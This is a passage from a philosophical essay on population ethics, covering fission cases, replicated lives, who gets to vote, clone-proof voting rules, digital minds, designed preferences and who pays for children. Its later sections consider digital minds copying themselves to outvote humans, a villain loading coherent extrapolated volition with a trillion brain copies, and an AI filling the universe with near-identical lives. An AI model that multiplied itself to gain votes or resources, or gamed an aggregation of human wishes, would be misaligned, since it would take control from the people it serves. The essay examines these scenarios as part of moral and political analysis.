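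The remaining answer is that neither Lefty nor Righty is extra, so both count in full. This fits the idea that splitting Anna benefits her, but it brings back the problems of total utilitarianism. Suppose a million people at the start of their lives could each either have a welfare of 100 or divide into 1,000 branches with a welfare of 1 each. Dividing raises the total from 100 million to 1 billion, so a view that adds up welfare requires it. Such a view also requires us to create a new branch of Anna with a welfare of 11 instead of relieving someone else's suffering by 10 units.

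Thornley's most extreme case imagines people who reproduce a little like amoebae. They divide every 70 years, and one branch dies soon afterwards while the other lives for another 70. If humanity survives, there will be 10<sup>17</sup> wonderful branches. The 8 billion people alive today could give up nearly everything good in their present lives to make survival slightly more likely. Adding up expected welfare requires this even if the chance improves by only about 8 in 100 million, because 8 billion is that fraction of 10<sup>17</sup>. (Thornley gives a figure ten times higher, which makes no difference to the argument.)

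A defender can say that these sacrifices at least benefit the people who make them. Thornley finds little comfort in this when the sacrifice is so large and the chance so small, but admits to having no further argument about that case. There is a further argument about the million people. In an ordinary repugnant conclusion, most of the people with mediocre lives would otherwise never have existed, whereas after fission all of them are continuous with someone who could have had a wonderful life.

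How much this damages a person-affecting view depends on why someone holds it. Narveson's reason was that benefits must go to somebody, and splitting Anna does benefit somebody who already exists. The problem is more serious for people who hold such a view mainly to avoid large populations with mediocre lives, because the view no longer rules those populations out.

### Running the same life again

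Lefty and Righty go on to lead different lives, but Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, considers lives that are exactly the same. In his example, Alice, Bob and several others are 21 and dying of a disease that has spared their brains. We can scan them and let each live on as software, in a rich simulated world with no contact with ours. Nothing in the simulation happens by chance, so a second run of Alice's life repeats the first in every detail. Kent asks whether we should run Alice's life *N* times or give *N* different people one life each.

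If every life has the same value and values add up, running another copy of Alice is as good as running a different person, so the choice depends on cost. Copying software is probably much cheaper than scanning another brain. If a scan costs 90 units and a run costs 1, a budget of 910 pays for scanning and running ten different people, or for scanning Alice once and running 820 copies of her.

Many people would resist choosing the 820 Alices. Kent distinguishes two views that could explain this. *Replication futility* is the view that running Alice's life again adds nothing, and *replication inferiority* is the weaker view that it adds less than a new person's life would. An eleventh orange is worth less to someone who has eaten ten, but this usual reason for diminishing value does not apply to Alice, because in each run she remembers none of the others. Any unfairness in giving Alice every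 life and Bob none is a reason to share lives out, but it does not make a repeated life worth less in itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences, not one. In a large enough universe, every possible human experience probably occurs somewhere. If repeating an experience added nothing (replication futility), torturing someone would add no suffering to the world. This seems a strong reason to reject replication futility for suffering, and it would be odd to count repeated agony but not repeated joy.

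Counting repetitions is also difficult. Kent points out that we could think of each wire in a computer as divided lengthwise, and so regard the computer as several running in parallel. Bostrom argues that in some cases there can be a fractional number of identical experiences. If thicker wires meant more experience, an owner could strengthen a machine's moral claims by giving it thicker wires.

Replication futility also needs a rule for lives that are nearly the same. Kent imagines runs that differ only because a spot in Alice's visual field is briefly a slightly different shade. That difference can hardly turn a worthless repetition into a life of full value. An AI programmed to maximise the number of valuable lives, with only the rule that exact copies add nothing, would fill the universe with trivial variations on a single person.

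To prevent that, we would need a measure of how different two lives are. With a sharp threshold, someone could make copies that differ just enough to pass it. With a gradual discount, ordinary people who lead similar lives might count for less than eccentrics. Kent suggests treating any two human beings alive today as different enough for practical purposes, but it is less clear whether two worker ants or two cows are. And if the range of possible lives is limited in a certain mathematical sense, any large enough population must include some very similar lives.

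Parfit thought that dividing was about as good as ordinary survival, even though the successors together would live twice as many years. Someone who holds a person-affecting view could use this to resist Thornley's case of the million people, since a thousand branches at welfare level 1 might be no better for the original person than one. But they would then have to explain how to count a branch that goes badly. If they counted only Anna's best branch, they would ignore Righty's agony.

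### Who votes on who votes

Votes raise the same question of who counts, but here the people who count also make the decision. Suppose five people live upstream and eight downstream, the upstream people want a dam, and someone asks whether the downstream people should have a vote. If only the upstream people decide this, the answer is no, by five to nothing, and if everyone decides, it is yes, by eight to five. Either group would vote to keep its own membership. This is the *democratic boundary problem*, and Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, traces it to the apparent impossibility of setting up democratic units democratically. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, adds that a decision made by the wrong group is not democratic, even if the voting method is fair.

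Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, describes the two leading solutions. The *all-affected principle* gives a say to all and only those whom a decision affects. The *all-subjected principle* gives a say to all and only those who are subject to it, for example because a law binds them. (A less popular solution relies on shared national or cultural ties.) Suppose a town is voting on a law that would divert a river:

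| Person | All-affected | All-subjected |
|---|---|---|
| Resident who uses the river | included | included |
| Farmer across the border who uses the river | included | excluded |
| Resident whom the change does not touch | excluded | included |

Both principles can extend the vote surprisingly far. In a paper collected in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman 2022), Robert Goodin recalls a half-serious remark that Latin Americans should vote in United States elections because the results affect them so much. He thinks the all-subjected principle would also take the vote well beyond present electorates.

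Who is affected may also depend on what the voters decide. Goodin's solution is to include everyone any possible decision might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* calls this expansive reading the only coherent one, although it leaves almost nobody out.

The difficulty is worse when a decision creates the people it affects. Suppose four people are considering a plan that would cost them 5 units of welfare each and create two people with 15 each. Arrhenius, in a paper in Bowman's collection, suggests that proxies could vote on behalf of future people. Let everyone's votes be in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose, and let existence count as a gain for a happy person. The result depends on whom the proxies represent:

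| Proxies represent | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 20 |
| Those who will in fact exist | 30 if the plan passes, 0 if it fails | 20 |
| Everyone who could exist | 30 | 20 |

These are much the same choices that divide presentists, actualists and total utilitarians. In the middle row, either result is consistent with the votes, because the result determines who has a vote. In the last row, the plan with the higher total welfare always wins, which illustrates Arrhenius's finding that some versions of the all-affected principle lead to total utilitarianism. Anyone who drafts a plan can then get it passed by adding enough happy people. A follower of Narveson would remove the two people's votes by denying that they have anything to gain by existing.

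The all-subjected principle gives a vote to everyone the law binds. Newcomers therefore get no say in whether they come into existence, but they can vote once they exist. If Ada loses a vote three to one and then makes three adult copies of herself, she and her copies win the next vote four to three. The all-affected principle also gives the copies votes, since the decision affects them as much as anyone.

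Miller also asks which issues a group may decide and to whom its decisions apply, which suggests a partial protection. If the valley's constitution barred votes on how to divide the grain, extra voters would be less useful to Ada. But the constitution would still need a rule for how much grain each copy gets.

### Duplicate options and false names

Designers of voting systems have dealt with problems that look similar. Two options are *clones* if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule is *independent of clones* if adding a clone of one option does not change whether any other option wins.

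Suppose five of nine villagers want to build a mill and the other four want a bridge. If each votes for one option, the mill wins. If the ballot also includes a second, almost identical mill, the mill's supporters may split three to two between the versions, in which case the bridge wins with four votes.

Under other rules, duplicating an option can help it win. Suppose each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. The bridge's supporters add a slightly worse bridge, which everyone ranks just below the original. The mill gets 10 points from its five supporters and none from the others. The original bridge gets 5 points from the mill's supporters and 8 from its own, so it wins with 13. A rule that compares options in pairs avoids both problems here, because the mill still beats each bridge by five to four. Schulze's beatpath method, which Thomas adapted to compare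 populations, is independent of clones.

Independence of clones applies to duplicate options on the ballot but not to duplicate voters. If two of the bridge's supporters copy themselves, the bridge has a majority of six to five. We could extend the idea by treating everyone with the same ranking as a single voter, but then the mill and the bridge would tie at one vote each, and five people who agreed would have no more influence than one person who disagreed with them.

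The other safeguard deals with people who take part more than once. A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by using several names. Equal sharing fails this test. If Ada invents two farmers and collects their grain, there are six names on the register, and she gets 60 sacks instead of 30. Sharing by plots of land would pass, as long as nobody could invent a plot. For a vote between two options, one false-name-proof rule chooses the option that every ballot supports and tosses a coin if the ballots disagree. Extra ballots cannot help a voter under this rule, but 99 people who disagree with one other person have only an even chance of getting their choice.

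The two invented farmers take exactly as much from the neighbours as Ada's two children did, but they do not eat. Checking identities is a good way to find false names, and we can cross those names off the register without hurting anyone. Two real copies of Ada, however, would pass any honest identity check, and each would be hungry without grain. A rule that removes every gain from multiplying must ignore how many beings need something, and that number usually matters morally.

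### Digital minds

It may never be possible to copy a biological human, but software is easy to copy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider what would follow if some software had conscious experiences and interests that mattered morally. If someone could pay for the hardware, a population of such minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population grows in centuries.

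"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" uses the more polite term *super-beneficiaries* for beings like Nozick's utility monster. A digital one might need fewer resources to live, feel more intense pleasure, or think thousands of times faster than a human. If it had a thousand years of experience in one calendar year, an extra calendar year would be worth much more to it than to us. Speed matters even on some person-affecting views, because a mind that already exists can benefit from running faster.

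If digital minds can be copied cheaply, they could strain ordinary institutions such as a universal basic income. Suppose a government divides 1 million units a year equally among 1,000 humans, who each need 500 to survive. Each receives 1,000. If 9,000 digital minds are added, everyone receives 100, which may be plenty for a digital mind but would leave the humans to starve. Dividing the money according to benefit would not help the humans either, since the amount that keeps a human alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

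The digital minds could also outvote the humans and change the property laws. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that digital beings with moral standing should probably have political representation. But "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

What counts as an instance is also unclear. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, notes that one model on one cluster of chips might act as a virtual friend to a hundred people. Shiller estimates future numbers by counting roles from the users' side, which would make this a hundred minds. That may be reasonable for a forecast, but as a voting rule it would let a company gain votes by signing up customers. Counting computations instead would give votes to whoever bought the most chips.

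Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what we would do if humans could copy themselves. We would probably change the constitution so that nobody could win an election by creating voters, and might require people to share their vote with their copies. (They also mention limits on reproduction.) If Ada shared her vote with three copies, each of the four would have a quarter of a vote, and their combined vote would be the same as hers was before.

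This seems a fair response to Ada, but it is harder on the copies. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings who function alike and have the same experiences should have the same moral status, however they came into existence. A copy with a quarter of a vote has less say than a neighbour who may be otherwise just like it. One can reply that equal moral status does not require equal votes, but in Bowman's collection Axel Gosseries argues that reducing elderly people's votes could damage their self-respect by suggesting that they are worth less, and copies might feel the same. The rule also gives little guidance on minds that companies create. A company has no vote to share, so its million assistants would either have no votes or need some other rule.

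Shulman and Bostrom see more room for compromise over resources. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99 per cent of everything and humans received 0.01 per cent, a total utilitarian would lose almost nothing. If digital minds had also made the world a million times richer, the human share would be a hundred times today's total wealth. People who disagree about population ethics could all find this division attractive in advance.

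Keeping the bargain is harder, because once the super-beneficiaries exist, a total utilitarian has a reason to give them the last 0.01 per cent too. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement, though they recognise that it may be wrong to design someone's preferences to secure their consent. Their suggestion would also rely on manufacturing voters, which is the practice the electorate is meant to be protected from.

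Experts disagree about how soon any of this might matter. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise in early 2025. They asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate what share of all digital welfare would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare ten years after its creation. The median answer was 7.5 per cent, the mean was 23.1 per cent and the most common answer was zero.

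Sceptics doubted that anyone would have a commercial reason to build super-beneficiaries, or that welfare grows in proportion to computing power. Others replied that even a few super-beneficiaries could account for most of the total. The survey probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously, so its figures are a rough guide at best. But the median participant expected digital minds to match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind. If that is right, large numbers of fairly ordinary minds are more likely to cause trouble than a few extraordinary ones.

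### Fixing the electorate by date

The choice of electorate is especially important under *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An extremely capable AI would work out what existing humans would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better, and then act on the wishes that most of them would share. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that this need not be a majority vote, because a few strong wishes can outweigh many weak ones. But the outcome still depends on the people whose wishes the AI starts from, whom Arbital calls the base.

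Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, objected that someone could fill the base with copies of himself. In his example, a villain who is losing the race to build such an AI scans his own brain and stores a trillion copies of it. He gives each copy a slightly different experience so that the AI will count them separately, but they are still similar enough to compress into little more space than one. The 8 billion other people then have less than 1 per cent of the weight.

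One reply is that the copies would not agree, since each would want to be the one in charge. This works only if their wishes are selfish in that way, and a trillion copies of a religious fanatic might agree about everything. Another reply is to give similar minds less weight, but this would also reduce the weight of any ordinary majority whose members think alike.

Arbital describes a further safeguard, though for a different problem. The extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project could block the result. The AI would then try again without anyone who would ignore other people's wishes if they had the power. This might well exclude the villain, but it would be less effective against a considerate person who made a trillion copies of themselves because they believed the world needed more people like them.

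The simplest fix is to count only humans who were alive on a set date, before anyone could make copies. This list is rigid, so later copies can't be added to it. If people who have died since then stay on the list, nobody can gain by killing opponents either, although the AI would have to work out the wishes of the dead. The choice of date needs a defence, because a list from 2000 gives more weight than a list from 1900 to groups that grew quickly in the twentieth century. It is also hard to say why having many children before the date should be legitimate if making copies after it is not.

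A comment on Arbital's page shows how easily people could disagree about whom to count. In it, Alice wants equal weight for everyone now alive, while Bob wants to include every creature whose wishes the AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, prefers weights based on present influence, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. Arbital defends the living as a simple group that people could agree on without a fight. The group includes young children and remote tribes, who have no power over the project, partly because ignoring them would be unkind and partly because they will have to live in the resulting world.

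That last reason also applies to many animals and to digital minds that do not exist yet. Critics object that a list of humans leaves these beings dependent on how much humans care about them. Few of us would accept a base containing only the head of the company that built the AI, even if told that this person would probably care about everyone else after enough reflection. People's treatment of farm animals gives some reason to fear that other sentient beings would do badly under a human list, and an AI could create enormous numbers of such beings.

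Arbital replies that if we ought to protect animals, people's extrapolated wishes will include protecting them, and that even a small minority with strong feelings could be enough. It also warns that animals' own extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and that we could regret giving them control. This is a reasonable argument against giving every sentient being a share of the decision, but a weaker one against requiring the AI to take their suffering into account, since that would not give them control.

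A less rigid version would treat the list as provisional and let the people on it decide whom to add. Neither the trillion copies nor the animals would have a part in that first decision. Like the five who lived upstream, the people on the list would decide among themselves whether anyone else should have a vote.

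## Creating beings in order to gain from their claims

Wei Dai's villain copies his own brain because he needs beings who want what he wants. Someone who could design minds could do this more easily by choosing what each new mind wants. This could benefit the designer even where nobody votes. If helping others means giving them what they want, as many people think, then whoever designs the wants can influence what everyone else ought to do.

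### Wants made to order

Suppose Ada wants to flood the valley's common meadow to make a fishpond, and her three neighbours want to keep the meadow. Each of these four wants has a strength of 10. For each outcome, the village adds up the strength of the wants it would satisfy and subtracts the strength of those it would frustrate, then chooses the outcome with the highest result. Ada can create six beings, each of whom wants a pond as strongly as Ada does.

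| Outcome | Wants satisfied | Wants frustrated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow, no new beings | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Pond, no new beings | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| Meadow, six new beings | 30 | 70 | −40 |
| Pond, six new beings | 70 | 30 | 40 |

The village should keep the meadow if the new beings don't exist, but make the pond once they do. The rule even favours creating them, because the pond with six new beings has the highest result. Ada would get the same figures by creating a single being whose desire for a pond had a strength of 60.

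An organization can also gain by designing beings who are easy to please. Suppose a charity's funding depends on how many wants it satisfies, and it has 900 coins to spend. Satisfying one of the villagers' wants costs 30 coins, so it could satisfy 30 of them. But if it costs one coin to create a being whose only wish is that two and two make four, the charity can create 900 of these beings and report 900 satisfied wants, while the villagers get nothing.

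We could avoid these results by denying that welfare depends on getting whatever one wants. Perhaps it consists of pleasure, or of a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that an altruist who thinks this way will sometimes help people in ways they would not have chosen. A grandmother may give her grandson a guide to wildflowers when he wanted a games console. A friend may buy you a luxury cruise when you would rather they had slightly improved humanity's chances of a good future. Carlsmith finds this especially awkward for people who doubt that there are objective facts about what is good for someone, since they cannot claim to know better than the recipient, only to prefer something else.

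Trying to satisfy everyone's wants equally leads to trouble too, at least when the wants are strange enough. Carlsmith would gladly add a tennis ball to a distant box for a man who weeps with longing for it, even though the man will never see the box. Clippy, an imaginary AI system that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world, is a harder case. If there were enough Clippies in distant star systems, satisfying wants equally would mean making paperclips instead of saving lives, even though the Clippies would never find out. If enough sadists wanted someone to suffer in a remote desert, it would mean torturing someone there. Carlsmith also imagines a machine that keeps producing AI systems with random goals, and an altruist who works ever harder to satisfy them all while wondering what the point is.

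The creator's power depends on wants counting only once their owners exist. We could try to remove that power by also counting the wants of merely possible beings. A merely possible Clippy would probably rather you made paperclips than made Clippy, since building Clippy would use up metal. But for every possible being that wants more paperclips, there is another that wants fewer. If we counted them all, their wants might cancel out and give us no guidance.

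Carlsmith concludes that altruists must accept that their own idea of a good life will shape the help they give. They need not force that idea on anyone, and they can still do a lot to help the beings they live alongside on those beings' own terms. Beings with very different aims can also make agreements that benefit them all. This limits what Ada can gain, because altruists would not have to serve every want she invents. It is less clear what agreement would be fair if one party had manufactured most of the others.

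### Willing servants

Some creators would want workers more than allies. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) discusses Steve Petersen's thought experiment about a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes an artificial person to any specification at the press of a button. Petersen argues that it is permissible to use it to make people who want above all to serve us.

Petersen's case differs from the earlier one, in which parents sell a child into lifelong service before conceiving it, because the child would presumably prefer to be free, while Petersen's servants would be glad of their work. The machine also does not override anyone's earlier wants, because the servants had none before it made them. They did not choose what to want, but neither did the rest of us. Our first desires came from evolution and upbringing, and we do not usually think that this makes it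 wrong for others to help us satisfy them.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza describe a more troubling servant, Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument whose makers gave it a deep desire to plunge into the sun and send back data. It knows why it has this desire, regards the mission as its own free choice, and feels intense pleasure as it dissolves. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that if the mission were trivial enough, Sun Probe would lack self-respect, and its makers would have done wrong by creating it that way. Its makers may also owe it a chance to reflect on its values and change them. Adam Bales makes a related argument that designing beings with moral status to be willing servants violates their autonomy.

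The self-respect objection relies on a standard for the worth of Sun Probe's life that Sun Probe does not share. That may be acceptable, but it is another case of an altruist putting their own idea of a good life ahead of the recipient's wants. Requiring that servants have a chance to reflect on their wants seems more neutral. However, a skilled designer could produce wants that survive any amount of reflection, so this requirement would mainly protect servants whose designers failed to do that.

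Bradley and Saad think real cases would be worse than either thought experiment, because nobody can instantly make a complex mind with exactly the right wants. They imagine a company that builds Emma, a computer emulation based on scans of human brains, and trains her to be safe and useful. During the training, which takes millions of years of Emma's subjective time, the company deceives her about where she is, erases her memories, adjusts her mind whenever she has an unwelcome thought, and deletes many versions of her.

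Bradley and Saad list *wrongful creation* among the wrongs. The company makes Emma for its own purposes, with no plan to love her or promote her happiness for her own sake. It can foresee that it will harm her, and that most of the harm will not be for her benefit. A couple who want children can appeal to the importance of raising a family in their own lives, but a company cannot, because it has no welfare. It also cannot easily appeal to a right to reproductive choice, since it admits that Emma could endanger everyone else.

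The company might answer that Emma's life is good on balance and that the only alternative was not to create her. Defenders of narrow views say much the same about non-identity cases. Bradley and Saad reply with an example of Schwitzgebel's, in which someone punches a colleague in the nose after helping her get a large pay rise. The colleague may be better off overall, but the punch still wronged her. The pleasure the company gives the final version of Emma also doesn't benefit the versions it deleted.

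Emma's consent would not solve the problem either. She cannot consent in advance to the process that makes her willing to consent, and she cannot give informed consent while the company is deceiving her. These are strong objections to the way the company treats Emma, but they apply less strongly to the Person-o-matic, whose servants are willing from the start and need not be deceived. Even so, Bradley and Saad doubt that using it would be clearly innocent.

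Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively take the more permissive view that designing an AI to have particular motives is not wrong in general, though some ways of doing it may be. They also warn that informed consent may not protect even an AI as capable as a human adult. If employers will pay for compliance, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself until its copies formed an enormous exploited underclass, even though every copy had agreed to its working conditions.

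They therefore suggest that creators should make only minds that are likely to approve of having been created, and should avoid making minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve. The second condition is needed because a designer can make a mind that is built to approve of its creation, so a being with a welfare of −50 might sincerely thank its maker.

Bostrom and Shulman would also prefer new minds whose combined preferences do not conflict strongly with those of everyone else. This would count against making Ada's six beings in the first place, so nobody would have to ignore them afterwards. But it favours the views of whoever already exists. In a society that approved of slavery, it would count against creating minds that would object.

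### Removing the reward

Creators would have less to gain if satisfying a new preference did no good in itself. Fehige (1998) argues in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* that, other things equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. This view, which he calls *antifrustrationism*, resembles the debit view of preferences that Singer considered.

*Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz, 2023) retells an example of Fehige's. Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. It is hard to believe we have done her a favour. In a similar case of Parfit's, someone injects you with a drug whose only effect is to make you wake every morning with a strong desire for more of it, which you can always satisfy at once.

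The political theorist Brian Barry adapted Narveson's slogan to express this thought, saying that we favour making desires satisfied but are neutral about making satisfied desires. Dietz calls such views *reactive*, and calls a view *proactive* if it treats each new satisfied desire as a benefit. Proactive views also have some intuitive support. Introducing a friend to a hobby they come to love seems good for them. Death also seems bad for a newborn baby, even though the baby has no desires about the coming decades that a longer life would satisfy.

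Fehige's view handles the charity case well. Creating the 900 easily pleased beings adds nothing, so the charity should spend its coins on the villagers. In the pond case, we count only the frustrated wants in the table. Keeping the meadow and creating nobody frustrates the fewest, at 10 units, so Ada should not create her six beings. But if she creates them anyway, the pond frustrates 30 units and the meadow 70, so the village should make the pond. Fehige's view removes any *moral* reason to create the beings, but Ada still gains by creating them if she is willing to do wrong.

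The view does not wrong beings who did not choose their wants, since their frustrations count in the same way as everyone else's. Its main drawback is that nothing can make up for a frustration. It implies that an empty world would be better than one in which billions of people had everything they wanted apart from a single paper cut.

Dietz gives a reason to doubt any reactive view that ignores the six beings' wants even after Ada has created them. Suppose a hypnotist makes someone want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis may not have benefited her, but now that she wants the book, it seems clear that getting it would. The same seems true if a bystander knows about the hypnosis in advance and has to order the book beforehand.

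An actualist about wants would accept this and count all and only the wants that people actually have or will have. As with happy children, nobody would have a duty to create new wants. But this view can be manipulated in the same way as actualism about people. If Ada makes the six beings and the village makes the pond, the actual wants are 70 to 30 in favour of the pond. If she does not make the beings, they are 30 to 10 in favour of the meadow.

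The problem also arises when nobody new comes into existence. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines being offered a pill that would replace his love for his family, philosophy and mountain biking with desires that are easier to satisfy, such as watching television. Here are some illustrative figures for how well each choice satisfies his old and new wants over his whole life:

| Choice | Present wants | Wants the pill would create |
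|---|---|---|
| Refuse the pill | 80 | 10 |
| Take the pill | 20 | 95 |

If Arneson refuses the pill, only his present wants are actual, and they favour refusing by 80 to 20. If he takes it, his present wants and the ones it gives him are all actual, and together they favour taking it by 115 to 90. Someone who slipped the pill into his coffee could therefore truthfully say that Arneson's actual wants favoured his taking it.

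Parfit responded to such cases by giving priority to a person's *global* preferences, which are about how their life as a whole should go. If Arneson would rather live as a husband and philosopher than as a contented viewer of television, we should respect that, however much he would enjoy watching. This protects people who already exist, but new beings have no earlier preferences to consult.

### Discounting designed wants

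A more direct remedy is to give less weight to wants that someone designed. To keep the meadow, the village would have to give the six beings' wants less than a third of the usual weight. With sixty beings, the weight would have to be less than one thirtieth of the usual. As with discounts on newcomers' welfare, any fixed weight above zero fails when there are enough beings.

Discounting can also reward manipulation. If designed wants count for less, Ada could hypnotise her neighbours into loving the meadow even more, then argue that their love should be discounted because hypnosis produced it. And it is hard to say which wants should count for less, since parents deliberately teach children to want an education and advertisers persuade adults to want particular shoes.

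The unfairness to the beings themselves depends on what they want. Ignoring a wish for a pond might disappoint them, but ignoring a thirst they were designed to have could cause them agony. Ronald Dworkin's distinction between *personal* preferences, about one's own life, and *external* preferences, about what other people should get, may help here. He argued that counting external preferences lets some people's welfare count twice. If the village ignored external preferences, Ada would gain nothing by making beings who merely wanted *her* to have a pond.

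Setting aside external preferences has a drawback in ordinary cases. Carlsmith describes a couple, Bob and Sally, who both care mainly about Sally's happiness. Someone could give each of them five units of pleasure, or give Sally nine and Bob none. Both prefer the second option, but an altruist who set aside external preferences would give them five each.

It also leaves Ada another method. She could make beings who live in water and would slowly dry out in a meadow. Their need for a pond would be as personal as hunger, and they would be no more responsible for it than a baby is for needing milk. The village could hardly ignore that need, but it might reasonably tell Ada to dig the pond on her own land.

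### When restraint selects against itself

The suggestion that Ada should pay also applies to her children. Under equal sharing, her neighbours supply most of the grain that her two children receive, but they could have children too. If every farmer had two children, the valley's twelve people would get 10 sacks each, and each household of three would be back to 30 sacks. A farmer who had no children while the others had two each would get only 12 sacks.

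The American ecologist Garrett Hardin described this kind of situation in 1968. A herder who puts an extra animal on common land gets all the profit from it but shares the losses from overgrazing with the other herders. Hardin thought having children was similar in a society that feeds every child, because parents can pass much of the cost of raising them to others.

Many people would respond by appealing to conscience. Hardin argued that this defeats itself in the long run. People who respond to the appeal will have fewer children than people who ignore it, so if children tend to resemble their parents, each generation will contain a smaller proportion of conscientious people. The argument applies whether children inherit the attitude through their genes or learn it at home. Hardin concluded that people should agree to coerce one another, and that nobody should have unlimited freedom to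 breed.

Suppose 90 people show restraint and have an average of one child each, while 10 others have an average of 1.5. (Each parent counts for half of each child, so one child each keeps numbers steady.) If every child adopts its parents' habits, the second group makes up 46 per cent of the population after five generations and 86 per cent after ten. But if a third of the second group's children adopt the majority's habits instead, the group stays at 10 people and its share of the population falls.

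The argument therefore depends on how closely children follow their parents in family size, and human children have not done so very closely. People from large families tend to have slightly larger families, but schools, work, contraception and the habits of friends have mattered far more. Since the 1960s, the world average has fallen from about five children per woman to fewer than two and a half, mostly without coercion. The economist Amartya Sen has pointed out that births fell at least as fast in the Indian state of Kerala, where women were unusually well educated, as in China under its one-child policy. This does not rule out the slow effect Hardin feared, but it shows that other causes can outweigh it for several generations.

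Compulsory limits on births can also lead to forced abortions and sterilisations, which are serious wrongs even when they reduce numbers. A government could instead withhold food or schooling from large families, but much of the punishment would fall on children. If conscientious people tried to keep up by having more children, they would help cause the overcrowding they wanted to prevent.

### Who should pay for children

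A less drastic policy lets people have as many children as they like, provided they bear the costs. These include care during childhood and the fair share of resources each child will be entitled to as an adult. Olsaretti discusses this policy under the name *Parental Provision* in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, and counts Eric Rakowski, Paula Casal and Andrew Williams among its defenders.

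The basic argument is that parents usually choose to have children, and other people should not have to pay for that choice. Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne, whom Olsaretti quotes, compare having a child to spending one's money. Suppose two people have 30 units each, and one of them uses up 20. That person cannot ask for half of the remaining 40 units, because the right to an equal share is a right to an equal *start*. Steiner and Vallentyne think a person who creates a third claimant is in the same position and cannot ask for the 60 units to be divided three ways.

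There are several ways to divide the valley's 120 sacks after Ada has two children. Suppose nobody can live on fewer than 10.

| Who bears the cost | Each neighbour | Ada | Each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ada's household, sharing equally | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Ada, who keeps nothing | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Ada down to 10 sacks, then her neighbours | about 23 | 10 | 20 |

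The second and third rows protect the neighbours completely, but the children get less than their neighbours because of a choice that Ada made. This is hard to defend on the principle that people should bear the consequences of their own choices, since the children made no choice. Strictly speaking, these rows also violate Parental Provision, which would require Ada to give each child a full share of 30. She has only 30 altogether, so Parental Provision implies that she should not have had two children.

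Even if that verdict is right, the children still need food once they exist. Olsaretti notes that defenders of Parental Provision can accept that other people must step in when parents cannot provide enough. They would regard this as an injustice to the neighbours, but a smaller one than leaving the children short. In the last row, Ada's own food falls from 30 sacks to 10, so she no longer gains any grain by having children, and the children get as much as they would under equal sharing. The neighbours still lose about 7 sacks each, because only so much can be taken from Ada.

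Olsaretti rejects Parental Provision. One of her objections is that if only parents have to provide for newcomers, then ideally each of us has a claim to a fair share against our own parents and nobody else. The people of a society would no longer be responsible for one another in the way egalitarians hope. People without children would also owe nothing to future generations and could burn as much fuel as they liked. Some environmentalists support Parental Provision because they think having many children is as bad as reckless consumption, so they would not welcome this result.

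Her other objection is that children also benefit people who are not their parents. Most of what a society can share out comes from people working together, and this cooperation cannot continue for long unless some of them have children. When today's adults are old, other people's children will grow their food and pay for their pensions.

Suppose that Ada's neighbours would have only 12 sacks each in old age if nobody in the valley had children, because they would be too weak to work the land. If Ada had one child, they would each have 30, and if she had two, they would each have 25. They might complain that the second child left them each with 5 fewer sacks, but they would still be much better off than if she had no children. Olsaretti argues that people have no right to benefit from others' children, and so cannot complain of benefiting less than they might have. If we compare the neighbours'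 position with a world where nobody has children, parents will rarely owe them anything, and Parental Provision would then do little to limit population growth.

This objection seems right about most of the wealth of a modern economy, but it is less convincing about things that nobody's work produces, such as land or the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon. If each child adds 30 sacks to the harvest as an adult, everyone in the valley can still have 30. But once the land yields as much as it can, the same harvest has to feed each extra worker too.

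Casal and Williams have argued that justice may require taxing parents whose children would leave everyone else worse off, but need not require paying parents whose children would leave others better off, because non-parents did not ask for the benefits. Olsaretti would reply that modern states spread the benefits beyond parents. A universal pension, for example, gives all pensioners, including those who never had children, a share of the taxes that the next generation pays. If everyone has a claim to those benefits, then having children is more like contributing to a joint project than like buying an expensive car, and fairness may require everyone to help with the costs.

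The argument from cooperation depends on the benefits reaching other people. A company that made a million digital workers, kept everything they earned, and left the government to pay for their upkeep would have no similar claim to public support.

### Paying in advance

Many of these problems arise because the resources for a child are due only after the child exists. Bruce Ackerman's version of Parental Provision, which Olsaretti quotes, avoids this. Ackerman imagines a million people who arrive on a new world with a million grains of manna, a resource that can become anything they want. They may have two million children if they first make investments that will yield at least two million grains by the time the children grow up. Under a similar rule, Ada could have her two children once she had improved the land enough to supply another 60 sacks a year.

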